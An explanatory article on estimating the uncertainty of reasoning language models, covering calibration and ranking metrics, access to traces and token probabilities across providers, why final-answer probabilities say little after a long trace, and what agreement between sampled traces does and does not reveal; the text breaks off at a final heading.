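# Uncertainty estimation for chain-of-thought and reasoning models

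## What does it mean to estimate a reasoning model's uncertainty?

Uncertainty estimation for language models is the attempt to give each answer a number that tracks how likely the answer is to be correct. It matters because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Reasoning models are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long stretch of intermediate text before they answer. This text is the reasoning trace, or "trace", which many papers call a chain of thought. Developers commonly use binary-reward training, a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The literature often calls it RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). For some reasoning models, developers skip that stage and fine-tune an ordinary model on traces that another reasoning model wrote. *Trace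 Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) also calls these reasoning models.

A binary reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, not on the model's confidence. A lucky guess receives the same reward as a sound derivation, and a wrong answer receives the same reward whether the trace before it was full of hesitation or had none. Training on such a reward may still produce usable confidence, but this has to be measured.

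Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's guide to reasoning in its Claude models, includes the question "What is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462?" The trace runs Euclid's algorithm in three lines. 1071 is twice 462 with 147 left over, 462 is three times 147 with 21 left over, and 147 is seven times 21 exactly, so the answer is 21.

Suppose you had to judge whether that 21 is correct without doing the arithmetic yourself. You could look at the trace, which may be short and smooth or long and full of backtracking. You could also look at the probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at every position it computes a probability distribution over possible next tokens, so the "21" may have had a probability of 99% or 40%. To produce that distribution, the network computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, and a small classifier can learn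 to predict correctness from them. You could ask the model how sure it is and get a stated confidence, such as "95%". Or you could run the question again. Sampling is random, so ten runs give ten different traces, and the share that end in 21 can serve as a confidence, a method called self-consistency.

Here, confidence means any number that is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. It need not be a probability. For example, negative trace length is a confidence measure if shorter traces lead to correct answers more often.

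### Calibration and discrimination

The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21 and always will be, so it is a little odd to call that answer "70% likely". The 70% only acquires a meaning across many answers. A confidence is calibrated if, among all the answers that get 70%, seven in ten are right, and likewise at every other level. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, write this as follows, with $\hat Y$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat P$ for the confidence:

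$$\mathbb{P}[\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p] = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

An answer counts as right when it has the same meaning as the reference answer, whatever its form. Mistakes by the person or program marking the answers affect every measure below, which is one reason to test on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where answers are easier to mark.

No real system satisfies the equation exactly, so researchers measure the distance from it. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighted by how many answers the bin holds:

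$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers five questions with confidences 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and the answers are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, in that order. The three answers at 0.9 have an accuracy of 0.67, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.23. The two at 0.6 have an accuracy of 0.5, a gap of 0.1. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the share of answers at each confidence, which is 3/5 × 0.23 + 2/5 × 0.1 = 0.18.

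The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $c_i$ and its outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-o_i)^2$$

For the five answers that is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.81 + 0.16 + 0.36)/5 = 0.27, and the one confident mistake accounts for 60% of it. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of being right is $p$ and the model reports $q$, the expected score is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is smallest at $q=p$. Because honest reporting gives the best expected score, statisticians call this a proper scoring rule. Mei and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning from human feedback leaves token probabilities badly calibrated because its training objectives are not proper scoring rules.

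Discrimination is how well the confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever scale it uses. The usual measure is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. With $n_+$ right answers and $n_-$ wrong ones:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i:\,o_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,o_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf 1[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[c_i=c_j]\Bigr)$$

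Three right and two wrong answers make six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The confidence ranks two pairs correctly, ties on three and gets one backwards. A tie counts as half, so AUROC is 3.5/6 = 0.58. Guessing gives 0.5, so this model's confidence is only slightly better than guessing at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Now keep the outcomes and change the confidences:

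| Confidences for the same five answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 for each right answer, 0.98 for each wrong one | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

(ECE here uses ten bins of equal width.)

The model got three of five right, so a constant confidence of 0.6 has zero ECE, but it is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Devic and colleagues criticize ECE on the same grounds, using a constant 70%. They don't mention that a constant can also beat the original confidences on the Brier score. It does so here because the original confidences are too high, which hurts their score more than their weak ranking helps it.

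The last two rows show that poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Lowering 0.9 to 0.67 and 0.6 to 0.5 removes the calibration error and leaves AUROC unchanged. Anyone with a set of marked answers to similar questions can rescale scores this way, though doing it on the same five answers, as in the table, makes the result look better than it should. Order-preserving rescaling cannot fix a poor ranking. In the bottom row, the scores are absurd as probabilities, but a cut-off at 0.985 perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones.

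This is the main reason to prefer AUROC for comparing methods, as Devic and colleagues do. They also give the practical reason that many signals have no natural scale. If a model writes "very likely", ECE and the Brier score depend on whether the researcher reads that as 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, while AUROC doesn't change as long as the phrases keep the same order. ECE isn't defined for trace length until someone converts token counts into probabilities.

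AUROC can also mislead. Studies usually compute it over a mix of easy and hard questions, so a signal that only separates the easy questions from the hard ones will score well. Such a signal is useful for deciding which questions to hand to someone else, but it doesn't help choose between two attempts at the same question.

### When to answer and when to abstain

The most direct use of a confidence score is to decide whether to give an answer. The system releases answers that score above a threshold and, for the rest, abstains or passes the question to a person or a stronger model. Such a system is measured by its coverage, which is the share of questions it answers, and its accuracy on those questions. In the five-answer example, a threshold of 0.9 cuts coverage from 100% to 60% and raises accuracy from 60% to 67%.

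The threshold for answering depends on what each outcome is worth. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $k$ points and abstaining earns 0, then answering has a positive expected score when $p - k(1-p) > 0$, that is, when $p > k/(1+k)$. With $k=4$ the threshold is 0.8. Setting the threshold this way requires $p$ to be a calibrated probability. The example model would release its three answers at 0.9, but only two of them would be right, so it would lose two thirds of a point per answer on average. A threshold tuned on past answers can work without calibration, provided that future questions resemble the past ones.

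*SELFDOUBT* scores a single reasoning trace by its wording and uses the score to accept or defer each answer. Across seven models and three reasoning benchmarks, it accepted 71% of answers, and 90% of those were correct, without using labeled answers from the target task. These figures are only informative alongside the accuracy on all questions. If a model were already right 88% of the time, deferring 29% of the questions to gain two percentage points would be a poor trade.

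### Which signals need which access

Researchers often divide uncertainty estimation methods into black-box methods, which use only the text a model returns, and white-box methods, which use its internal numbers. This division is too coarse for reasoning models because a service can return the answer but withhold the reasoning trace.

| Signal | What the user needs |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The text of the answer |
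| Agreement between repeated answers | The text of several answers |
| Trace length | A count of the tokens in the trace |
| Words of doubt, scores for single steps | The full text of the trace |
| Token probabilities and their entropy | Probabilities at each position |
| Classifiers on hidden states | The model's weights |

Most large commercial providers give far less access than the bottom row of this table describes. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning tokens of its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, but it offers a summary to developers who opt in. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers also cannot request token probabilities when reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow them to turn it off. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, but the probabilities are then for an answer produced without a reasoning trace.

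Anthropic has no setting that returns the raw chain of thought. Its recent models return no thinking text by default, and developers who request it get a summary written by a different model. A method that counts words like "wait" or "maybe" would therefore be counting words chosen by the summarizing model. Asking Claude to repeat its reasoning in the answer is not a reliable alternative, because several recent models may refuse. Similarly, xAI's *Model Capabilities* describes Grok models as returning reasoning content only in encrypted form.

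Google also returns summaries for its Gemini 2.5 and 3 series. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, the developer J_Kvt reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned token probabilities but the newer 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. The reply was that the omission was intentional for all 3.X models.

The exception is the Chinese lab DeepSeek, whose service returns the trace as plain text (DeepSeek, *Thinking Mode*). It also provides log-probabilities for tokens in both the trace and the answer, with up to 20 alternatives at each position (DeepSeek, *Chat Completions API*). Twenty alternatives are enough for most purposes, but an entropy computed from them is approximate because the rest of the vocabulary is missing.

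Trace length is a signal that remains available from nearly every provider. OpenAI, Google and xAI report how many reasoning tokens a request used, though they withhold the tokens themselves, and Anthropic bills for the full thinking, so at least the total appears on the bill. Repeated sampling is also still possible, but users have less control over it than they once did. OpenAI no longer accepts the temperature setting (which governs how random the sampling is) when reasoning is on, and DeepSeek ignores it in thinking mode.

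Mei and colleagues tested commercial models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, and relied on the models' stated confidence because they could not access the internals. Devic and colleagues used open models of 7 and 32 billion parameters so they could examine token entropies and compare models before and after reasoning training. Much of what researchers outside the big labs can learn about token probabilities and hidden states will come from open models like these, and it may not apply to the strongest systems.

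### What a long trace changes

Researchers developed many of these methods on models that answered in a sentence or two. Long reasoning traces cause a few problems for them, most obviously higher cost. OpenAI says one request can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which it bills at the output price. Sampling ten more one-line answers to a question costs almost nothing, but sampling ten more traces of 20,000 tokens each adds 200,000 tokens to the bill.

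A long trace also gives the model more chances to make a mistake, and the mistake can be far from the answer. In the greatest common divisor example, the model might write 157 as the first remainder instead of 147. It could then carry out the rest of Euclid's algorithm correctly, getting remainders of 148, 9, 4 and 1, and give 1 as the answer. Only the first line contains an arithmetic error, so the error may barely affect a score averaged over the whole trace.

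The model computes its answer from the text it has just written. At the end of the faulty trace, the probability it assigns to "1" is therefore conditional on everything above, including the mistake, and may well be close to 100%.

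## Why does the probability of the final answer say so little after a long trace?

When a model answers without reasoning first, the probability of its answer is a fairly good signal of whether it is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested four models on multiple-choice questions with reasoning off. The rescaled probability of the chosen option had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the models' stated confidence in the same answers.

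After a trace, the model often only has to copy a number it has already written, like the 21 in the greatest common divisor example, so the answer's probability mostly reflects how easy that number is to copy.

### Uncertainty between traces and within a trace

Write $x$ for the question, $r$ for a trace and $a$ for an answer. The probability that the model ends up giving answer $a$ is a sum over every trace it might write:

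$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(a\mid r,x)$$

The probability at the answer token is $p(a\mid r,x)$, the probability of the answer $a$ given the prompt $x$ and the one trace $r$ that the model sampled. It doesn't account for how likely the model was to write a different trace that led to another answer.

Entropy shows how much this omission matters. The entropy of the answer distribution is $H(A\mid x)=-\sum_a p(a\mid x)\ln p(a\mid x)$. It is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 0.69 if it splits evenly between two. (The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural.) Treating the trace $R$ and the answer $A$ as random variables, the entropy splits into two parts:

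$$H(A\mid x)=I(A;R\mid x)+H(A\mid R,x)$$

$I(A;R\mid x)$ is the mutual information between the trace $R$ and the answer $A$, which is the uncertainty about the answer that comes from not knowing which trace the model will write. $H(A\mid R,x)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the trace is written. The probability at the answer token reflects only $H(A\mid R,x)$, and very little uncertainty remains after a trace that ends with "so the answer is 21".

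Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and six traces conclude A while four conclude B. At the answer token, the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the answer that trace reached and 0.01 to the other. The entropy within one trace is $-0.99\ln 0.99-0.01\ln 0.01$, or about 0.06 nats. Averaged over the ten traces, the probability of A is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598, and the entropy of a 0.598 to 0.402 split is about 0.67 nats. So 92% of the model's uncertainty lies between traces. Someone who runs the model once sees a probability of 99% for whichever answer comes up, although the model answers A only about 60% of the time.

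The split is an identity, so it holds for any model. Whether $H(A\mid R,x)$ is small in practice is an empirical question.

### How settled the answer is by the end

The probability of the final answer can be much higher than the 0.99 in the example. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) took 64 samples from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model prompted to reason step by step, on each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Bahuguna measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the chosen option letter minus that of the best alternative. If the answer token revealed the model's uncertainty, the margin should be small in samples that disagree with the model's most common answer to the same question. On 69 questions held back for this test, the median margin in those samples was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to one.

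The margin carries some information about correctness. Pooled over all questions, 82% of correct samples had a margin above 10 nats, compared with 76% of incorrect ones, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. But that comparison mixes easy and hard questions. When Bahuguna compared correct and incorrect samples of the same question, the difference was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −5.0 to +2.1, so the margin gives no detectable help in choosing between two conflicting attempts at one question.

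That result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model with no reasoning training. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They cut traces off after every sentence, forced the model to answer, and recorded the probability of its top answer. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, this probability was mostly near either its level with no trace or its final level. The largest jump after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest.

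The jump in confidence often came early, 13–23% of the way through the trace for a Gemma 4 model and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. The text after the jump hardly changed the answer, even when it included more rechecking and hedging. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning substantially raised the model's confidence, which made them more likely to find a jump. Still, in traces like these, a probability measured at the end comes long after the answer has settled.

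### The vision-language experiments

Even when probabilities are high, they could still rank answers well if correct answers scored slightly higher than wrong ones. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested this in *The Cost of Reasoning* with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They ran four open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters with and without a prompt to think step by step, and also compared Qwen3-VL-8B with its reasoning-trained "Thinking" version. The four datasets cover general knowledge (OK-VQA), visual mathematics (MathVista), expert-level questions (MMMU-Pro-Vision) and pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet). The last is a control, because reasoning should help little with identifying breeds.

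Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio. It tracks how fast the error rate falls as the system rejects its least confident answers, and it is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, where "agreement" is self-consistency over ten samples:

| Dataset | Answer probability: no reasoning | Prompted reasoning | Thinking model | Agreement: no reasoning | Prompted reasoning | Thinking model |
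|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| MathVista | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

On MathVista, accuracy rose from 64% without reasoning to 80% for the Thinking model, but the answer probability became no better than chance at ranking answers. The decomposition roughly predicts that the token probability is the better signal without a trace and the samples are better with one. Without a trace, the token probability gives $p(a\mid x)$ directly, while ten samples give only a noisy estimate of it. With a trace, only the samples still reflect the variation between traces.

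Calibration followed a similar pattern. Of the sixteen model-dataset pairs with a no-reasoning baseline, reasoning worsened the expected calibration error (ECE) of the answer probability in thirteen and improved the ECE of agreement in all sixteen.

There are exceptions. Agreement also got worse on pet breeds, and the Thinking model's answer probabilities kept much of their usefulness on MMMU-Pro-Vision. Averaging the logarithms of those probabilities over ten samples ranked answers better than agreement did (0.56 against 0.46).

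Welch and colleagues attribute this mainly to "implicit answer conditioning", meaning that the trace implies the answer before the model gives it. They found that confidence in the eventual answer rose over the trace at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. When they masked every exact mention of the predicted answer in the traces for 3,900 OK-VQA questions and rescored the same answer, the rejection ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 it had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

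That is strong evidence for OK-VQA, where traces average about 50 tokens and mostly just name the answer. These short traces also show that the problem doesn't require a long one. On MathVista, the same masking raised the ratio only from 0.12 to 0.20, compared with 0.52 without reasoning. This is probably because a derivation still implies its result after the result is masked, but masking also damages the mathematics, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

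### A sign that flips at fixed weights

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one usually means comparing two sets of weights. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoids this by using Qwen3 models, in which reasoning can be switched on or off. Althoubi fitted a linear formula that predicts correctness on the 500 competition problems of MATH-500 from six signals, including the answer's log-probability. For Qwen3-8B, the coefficient of the answer's log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. So with reasoning on and the other five signals held equal, a more probable answer was more likely to be wrong.

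At 32 billion parameters, the weight was negative both with reasoning off (−0.080) and with it on (−0.379), so the sign did not flip. Two Olmo-3 reasoning models also had negative weights, and two Gemma-3 models without reasoning had positive ones.

Althoubi explains this by saying that the probability reflects how firmly the trace settled on an answer, and that among wrong answers a firmer commitment is a worse sign. This fits the paper's wider finding that reasoning makes a model's errors more alike. But the flip in the weight's sign is weaker evidence than it seems, because the weights are reported without confidence intervals, and a signal that overlaps with others in the same formula can get a negative weight even if it would get a positive one on its own.

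Entropy at the answer tokens, a measure closely related to answer probability, separated correct from incorrect answers slightly better than chance for Qwen3-8B. Its AUROC averaged 0.54 over five benchmarks with reasoning on and 0.58 with it off. Even with reasoning off, the model wrote about 1,200 tokens per MATH-500 problem, compared with 5,250 with it on, so the answer followed a derivation in both conditions. The safer interpretation is that answer probability adds little information about correctness and that even the direction of the relationship can change between settings, so it would be a mistake to treat a high value as a warning sign.

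### Why the probability of the whole trace is not a repair

The answer token's probability leaves out the uncertainty between traces, but scoring the trace and answer together, as $p(r\mid x)\,p(a\mid r,x)$, gives a number that depends mostly on the trace's length, because its logarithm is the sum of every token's log-probability. At an average of −0.2 nats per token, a 1,000-token trace scores −200 and a 1,500-token trace scores −300. Lowering the final answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.6 changes the score by only half a nat.

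Each choice between wordings such as "so" and "therefore" also lowers a trace's probability without changing the argument. And because many traces can lead to the same answer, the most likely trace may not end in the most likely answer. If one trace with probability 0.2 ends in A and eight traces with probability 0.1 each end in B, the most likely trace gives A, but the model outputs B 80% of the time.

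Dividing by length creates a different problem. In Bahuguna's samples, which averaged 602 tokens, mean entropy was 0.2232 nats over the whole text and 0.2237 without the answer token, while entropy at the answer token was 0.0536. The average therefore measures almost entirely how predictable the prose is. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) likewise warns that a length effect in trace scoring can be mistaken for a signal of correctness.

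However, *PiCSAR* (Ong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) got good results from a version of this score. It sampled six traces per question, added the log-probability of each trace to that of its answer, and kept the answer with the highest total. On three reasoning models of up to 8 billion parameters and seven benchmarks, this beat the paper's baselines, including majority voting, in 19 of 21 comparisons. The largest gain was on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam, where one model went from 47.8% with voting to 61.1%. The exam has only 30 questions, so that is four more right answers.

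Some of the gain probably comes from favoring short traces, which tend to be right more often. Trace length can't explain all of it, because a version that divides the trace term by length did about as well. In that version the trace term is usually a fraction of a nat, so the answer term probably decides most of the choices. Ong and colleagues measure the answer term by showing a model the trace in a separate prompt and asking for the final answer. Smaller models can measure it with little loss of accuracy.

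The probability of the final answer may reflect whether that answer follows from the trace, and so be low for traces that trail off or contradict themselves. $H(A\mid R,x)$ can be small on average but large for a few bad traces. Discarding those traces helps somewhat, but it doesn't address coherent traces with a mistake near the start.

### What still carries information

The distribution of answers over repeated traces shows uncertainty that the answer token's probability does not. Althoubi computed entropy at the answer tokens and entropy over eight sampled answers, using the same samples from eight models. Entropy at the answer tokens had an average AUROC between 0.45 and 0.62 depending on the model, while entropy over the sampled answers had 0.83 to 0.88. But entropy over the sampled answers only measures how much they disagree, so it misses a wrong answer that every trace reaches, and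 it requires several full traces per question.

The less compute-intensive option is to use signals from before the model reaches its conclusion. Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b often passed through other answers before settling, and gave these temporary guesses an average probability of 0.69. Forcing an answer at that stage can reveal alternatives that no longer appear at the end. Bahuguna also cites work by Iwase and colleagues (2026), who cut traces from reasoning models partway and regenerated the rest. Regeneration reproduced the original answer more often when the original trace was correct, and how often it did so distinguished correct from incorrect attempts at the same question with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.80.

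It is hard to know where in the trace to measure uncertainty. The place where the answer first appears may already be too late, since *TERMINATOR* (2026) reports that token confidence typically spikes there. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) defines a "commitment point", the position at which token uncertainty is most informative about failure and after which it is mostly noise. Bahuguna reports such a point in 14 of the 23 model-dataset combinations tested. In the other nine, predictions of failure kept improving to the end of the trace, so stopping the measurement early would have lost information.

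## What does agreement between traces show?

Repeated sampling avoids the problem of where in a trace to look, because it uses only the final answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed it as a way to get more answers right. They prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled many traces at random instead of always taking the most probable next token, and returned the answer that the most traces reached. If $m$ traces end in the answers $a_1,\dots,a_m$, the winner is

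$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1[a_i=a]$$

In one question, a cyclist makes a 60-mile trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM-540B chose the most probable token at each step, it left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled traces both reached 25, one by calculating 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by calculating 45 − 20. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, taking the most common answer from 40 traces raised the model's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

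Wang and colleagues also noticed that the share of traces behind the winning answer rose and fell with accuracy, and suggested using it as an estimate of uncertainty. That share is the confidence that self-consistency gives:

$$c=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1[a_i=\hat a]$$

The share of traces that give the most common answer is a coarse measure of confidence, since eight traces allow at most eight values. It also ignores how the remaining traces are split. If six of ten traces answer 21, the confidence is 0.6 whether the other four all answer 1 or each give a different number. Answer entropy distinguishes the two cases, at 0.67 and 1.23 nats, but it rates the second as more uncertain even though no answer other than 21 appears more than once there.

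### Grouping answers by meaning

To count votes, a program has to decide when two answers are the same. This is easy for integers and option letters, but with free-form answers, exact matching would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) addresses this with semantic entropy, the entropy over groups of answers that share a meaning. In the paper's example, a model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94 nats. Merging the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

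A second, smaller language model groups the answers by judging entailment, or whether one statement follows from another. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other, given the question. One direction isn't enough, because "a city in Europe" follows from "Paris" but not the other way round. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and opens a new group if none matches.

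Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version of semantic entropy that needs no token probabilities. It uses the share of samples in each group as that group's probability and performed about as well as the original. With ten samples per question, the original version averaged an AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of tasks and models, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings. These results are for ordinary models answering in a sentence. For a reasoning model, only the final answers need grouping, however much the traces differ.

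The grouping can go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, so the model looked uncertain about the date even though its answers didn't conflict.

### Do wrong answers scatter?

Agreement between traces is evidence of correctness only if correct traces reach the same answer more often than incorrect ones do. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that they do. This is reasonable because a problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent mistakes should rarely produce the same wrong answer. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) still gives this explanation for why voting works.

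Suppose four of ten traces reach the right answer. If the other six give six different wrong answers, the vote picks the right answer with a confidence of 0.4. If all six give the same wrong answer, the vote picks that answer with a confidence of 0.6. Accuracy per trace is 40% in both cases.

On hard questions, a vote over many samples is often less likely to be right than a single sample. Bahuguna found this on 56.6% of GPQA Diamond questions for Qwen2.5-7B, using 64 samples per vote. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9%, because voting helped a lot on some of the other questions. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time.

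Althoubi measured how much wrong answers coincide and whether reasoning changes this. The main comparison is again between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. Each Qwen3 model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. The problems came from MATH-500, two sets of competition mathematics (AIME and AMC), GPQA Diamond (four options per question), and MMLU-Pro (academic questions with ten options). Four Olmo-3 and Gemma-3 models also answered each problem eight times, which brought the total to 74,944 samples, half of them from Qwen3.

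The measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, are the same. For a problem with $n$ wrong samples, of which $n_a$ give the wrong answer $a$:

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose a model answers the greatest common divisor question eight times. Three traces end in the correct answer, 21, and the other five end in 1, 1, 1, 3 and 7. The five wrong answers form ten pairs, three of which match, so the index is 3/10 = 0.3. It would be 0 if all five wrong answers differed and 1 if they were all the same.

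Averaged over problems with at least two wrong samples, the index rose in all ten comparisons when reasoning was on:

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

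If wrong answers were spread evenly across the wrong options, the index would be about 0.33 on GPQA Diamond and 0.11 on MMLU-Pro. Errors therefore cluster heavily even with reasoning off, and reasoning increases the clustering.

There is an obvious objection to this comparison. Reasoning makes the model more accurate, so fewer problems have two wrong samples, and the ones that do may be unusual. At 8B on MATH-500, 25 problems qualified with reasoning on and 117 with it off. Perhaps the 25 are simply the ones with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that qualified in both modes. The index still rose in nine of nine comparisons, by a median of 0.124 instead of 0.133. (The tenth, AMC at 32B, had only seven such problems, below the minimum of ten that Althoubi had set in advance.)

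The evidence is consistent but not precise. All ten comparisons showed a rise, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries if they were independent. But they come from two models in the same family and aren't fully independent, and four of the ten have 95% intervals that include zero. The other models showed a similar pattern on MATH-500, where all four set-ups with reasoning had a higher index than all four without it. There were exceptions to this ordering on the two multiple-choice benchmarks.

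Althoubi doesn't establish why this happens. A plausible reason is that a long trace lets the model catch arithmetic slips, which differ from run to run, but leaves errors that repeat in every run, such as a misreading of the question or a false belief.

### Why voting still helps

If reasoning makes errors coincide, voting should help reasoning models less, and at first it seemed to help them less. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points for the four set-ups with reasoning and 3.5 points for the four without.

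Most of that difference comes from how much room each model had to improve. Qwen3-8B went from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning on, and from 84.4% to 89.4% with it off. These gains remove 31% and 32% of the remaining errors. The average reductions over the two groups of four are 25.0% and 24.9%, so the threefold difference disappears, and Althoubi withdrew it as a finding.

More concentrated errors did not make the vote less accurate, because the way errors are distributed only matters on problems where the model is usually wrong. If most samples are right, the right answer wins however the others are distributed. Althoubi measured the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, including those with no right samples. For the Qwen3 models, this share averaged 36.9% with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on, a 2.7-fold reduction. The share fell in all ten comparisons, though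 only by a factor of about 1.4 on GPQA Diamond.

Within that smaller set, the vote may well do worse for reasoning models. When some but fewer than half of the samples were right, the vote picked the right answer in 9.8% of cases for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This fits the concentration result, but there were few such problems and the difference could be chance (p = 0.10).

The two effects roughly cancel for accuracy, but they still matter to someone who uses agreement as a measure of confidence, because the remaining wrong answers will tend to have more votes.

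### Errors that every sample repeats

In the extreme case, a model gives the same wrong answer every time, which Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's most probable answer, sampled 15 more, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They then tested whether several methods could distinguish these errors from correct answers, and repeated the test with an equal number of errors that varied between samples.

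Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones, which is no better than guessing. Sixteen matching answers give an entropy of about zero whether they are right or wrong. A classifier on the model's hidden states did better, at 0.75 to 0.86 when its training questions came from the same dataset, so the hidden states sometimes contain information about correctness that agreement between answers doesn't capture.

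Self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models tested, which ranged from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. These were ordinary models answering short trivia and science questions, so the results don't show how common self-consistent errors are after long traces. Althoubi compared the rate of unanimous errors with reasoning on and off, but withdrew the comparison because it depends on how accurate the model is to begin with.

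A second model may help detect errors that the first makes consistently. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But different models can also agree on a wrong answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six science questions on which four different models all gave the same supposedly wrong answer. On one, they all counted 2,500 revolutions where the reference answer was 3,536, because they set the problem up the same way. On another, they gave an energy per mole where the reference gave the same quantity per gram. Two of the six were purely marking errors, such as "1, 2, and 4" failing to match "1, 2, 4". In any study, some unanimous errors will be correct answers that were marked wrong.

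### Agreement on a letter

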